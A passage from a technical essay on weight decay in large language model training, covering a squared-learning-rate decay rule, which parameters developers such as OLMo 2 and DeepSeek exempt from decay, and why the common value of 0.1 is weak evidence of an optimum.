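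$$2k\eta^2\rho^2 = \eta^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2k}}$$

where $\rho$ is the typical size of a weight. The learning rate has cancelled out. Under ordinary decay the weights settle at $\sqrt{\eta/2\lambda}$ and so shrink as the rate falls, which partly offsets the smaller steps. Under the squared rule the weights keep their size, and the relative step falls in full proportion to the learning rate.

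Measurements agree with this fairly well. According to Apte, Inkling's developers report that the rule kept the overall size of the weights stable across training lengths. In his own largest runs, the weights shrank about 60% from their peak with ordinary decay and stayed nearly constant when decay followed the squared rate.

Hyperball has the same kind of decay built in. Yuan and colleagues pointed out that its rescaling shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta^2/2$ at each step. Inkling is therefore the closest of these large models to one trained with a fixed-norm optimiser, although its developers let the norm settle instead of fixing it.

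Every model in the first table was trained with weight decay, and none used an optimiser that fixes the norm exactly. Apte wrote in July 2026 that developers had not widely adopted weight normalisation of this kind, and the largest Hyperball model described earlier has only eight billion parameters.

### Parameters that developers exempt

Many developers apply decay to the main weight matrices but not to some smaller groups of parameters. A theoretical reason is that decay can worsen the fit where the size of a weight affects the output, as it does for normalisation gains and the output layer. Developers are less consistent in practice than this reasoning would predict.

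OLMo 2's developers exempted the embedding table from weight decay to make training more stable. Decay had made the embedding vectors small, and the gradient that passes back through a normalisation layer is inversely proportional to the size of the layer's input. Halving an embedding vector therefore doubles its gradient, so very small embeddings can cause very large gradients in the first layers. The drawback, described earlier, is that the table keeps growing without decay.

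DeepSeek's practice changed within a few months. For DeepSeek-V4, its developers trained the embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation gains with AdamW at λ = 0.1, so all of these had decay. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a different arrangement:

| Parameters | Optimiser | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Main weight matrices | Muon | Yes |
| Normalisation gains | AdamW | Yes |
| Biases and scaling factors | AdamW | No |
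| Embeddings and output layer | Momentum with balanced rows and columns | No |

The new optimiser in the last row evens out the size of the updates across tokens and across features. DeepSeek adopted it mainly to save memory. The model has an additional 196 billion parameters in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens, and Adam would store two running averages for each of these parameters, while the new optimiser stores one. DeepSeek changed the decay when it changed the optimiser, so the change is not evidence that decaying the embeddings was harmful.

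Continuing to decay the gains is more surprising, since gains are often exempted. Apte, for example, exempted both gains and embeddings in his experiments. Judging by D'Angelo and colleagues' runs, decaying the gains at ordinary strength probably matters little.

Small gains can also help when a developer stores a model's intermediate results in few bits. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens, with 512 numbers in each entry, and stores most of each number in four bits. The largest gain in the trained model is about 1, so after normalisation no number in an entry can exceed about $\sqrt{512}$, or 22.6, and the developers could leave out an extra scaling factor. But the format can represent numbers up to 2,688, so gains a hundred times larger would still have fitted, and decay was probably not essential.

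### How much weight common practice deserves

The success of these models shows that weight decay of around 0.1 does no great harm, even with more than a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. It gives little evidence about whether a different value, or no decay at all, would have worked better. Testing that at this scale would require a second run that differs only in its decay, and that run would use as much compute as the first.

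Research papers openly copy the value of λ, so the agreement between recipes does not count as several independent findings. *More Expressive Feedforward Layers* (2026), which tests new designs for part of the transformer, tunes the learning rate for its smaller models but takes λ = 0.1 from "standard Llama pre-training practice". *Let's Scale Step by Step* uses λ = 0.1 in every experiment, although its batch size ranges from 0.5 million to 32 million tokens. If the best λ rises in proportion to the batch size, it would vary up to 64-fold over that range, other things being equal.

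Developers could keep copying a poor default for a long time, because the loss changes little near the best λ. They would not notice a twofold error without a careful sweep, and would have no reason to suspect λ if the model trained smoothly. The common use of 0.1 therefore suggests that it is usually tolerable, but is weak evidence that it is the best value and even weaker evidence that the GPT-3 paper's explanation for it was correct.

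The two rules from 2026 deserve somewhat more trust because their developers checked at least part of what the rules do. K2-Horizon's developers ran small experiments to choose the timescale, and Inkling's developers observed that the size of the weights stayed stable. Neither check was a test of the final loss at full scale.

The leading closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do not publish the weight decay of their current models, so the evidence is indirect. Kosson and colleagues note that the GPT-4 report cites a central paper on µP, the method for carrying learning rates from narrow models to wide ones, and that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest its use. With AdamW, µP works well only if λ rises as the learning rate falls, so developers who rely on it may have switched away years ago from a fixed λ of 0.1. That is a guess, but the open recipes may not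 represent the strongest models.
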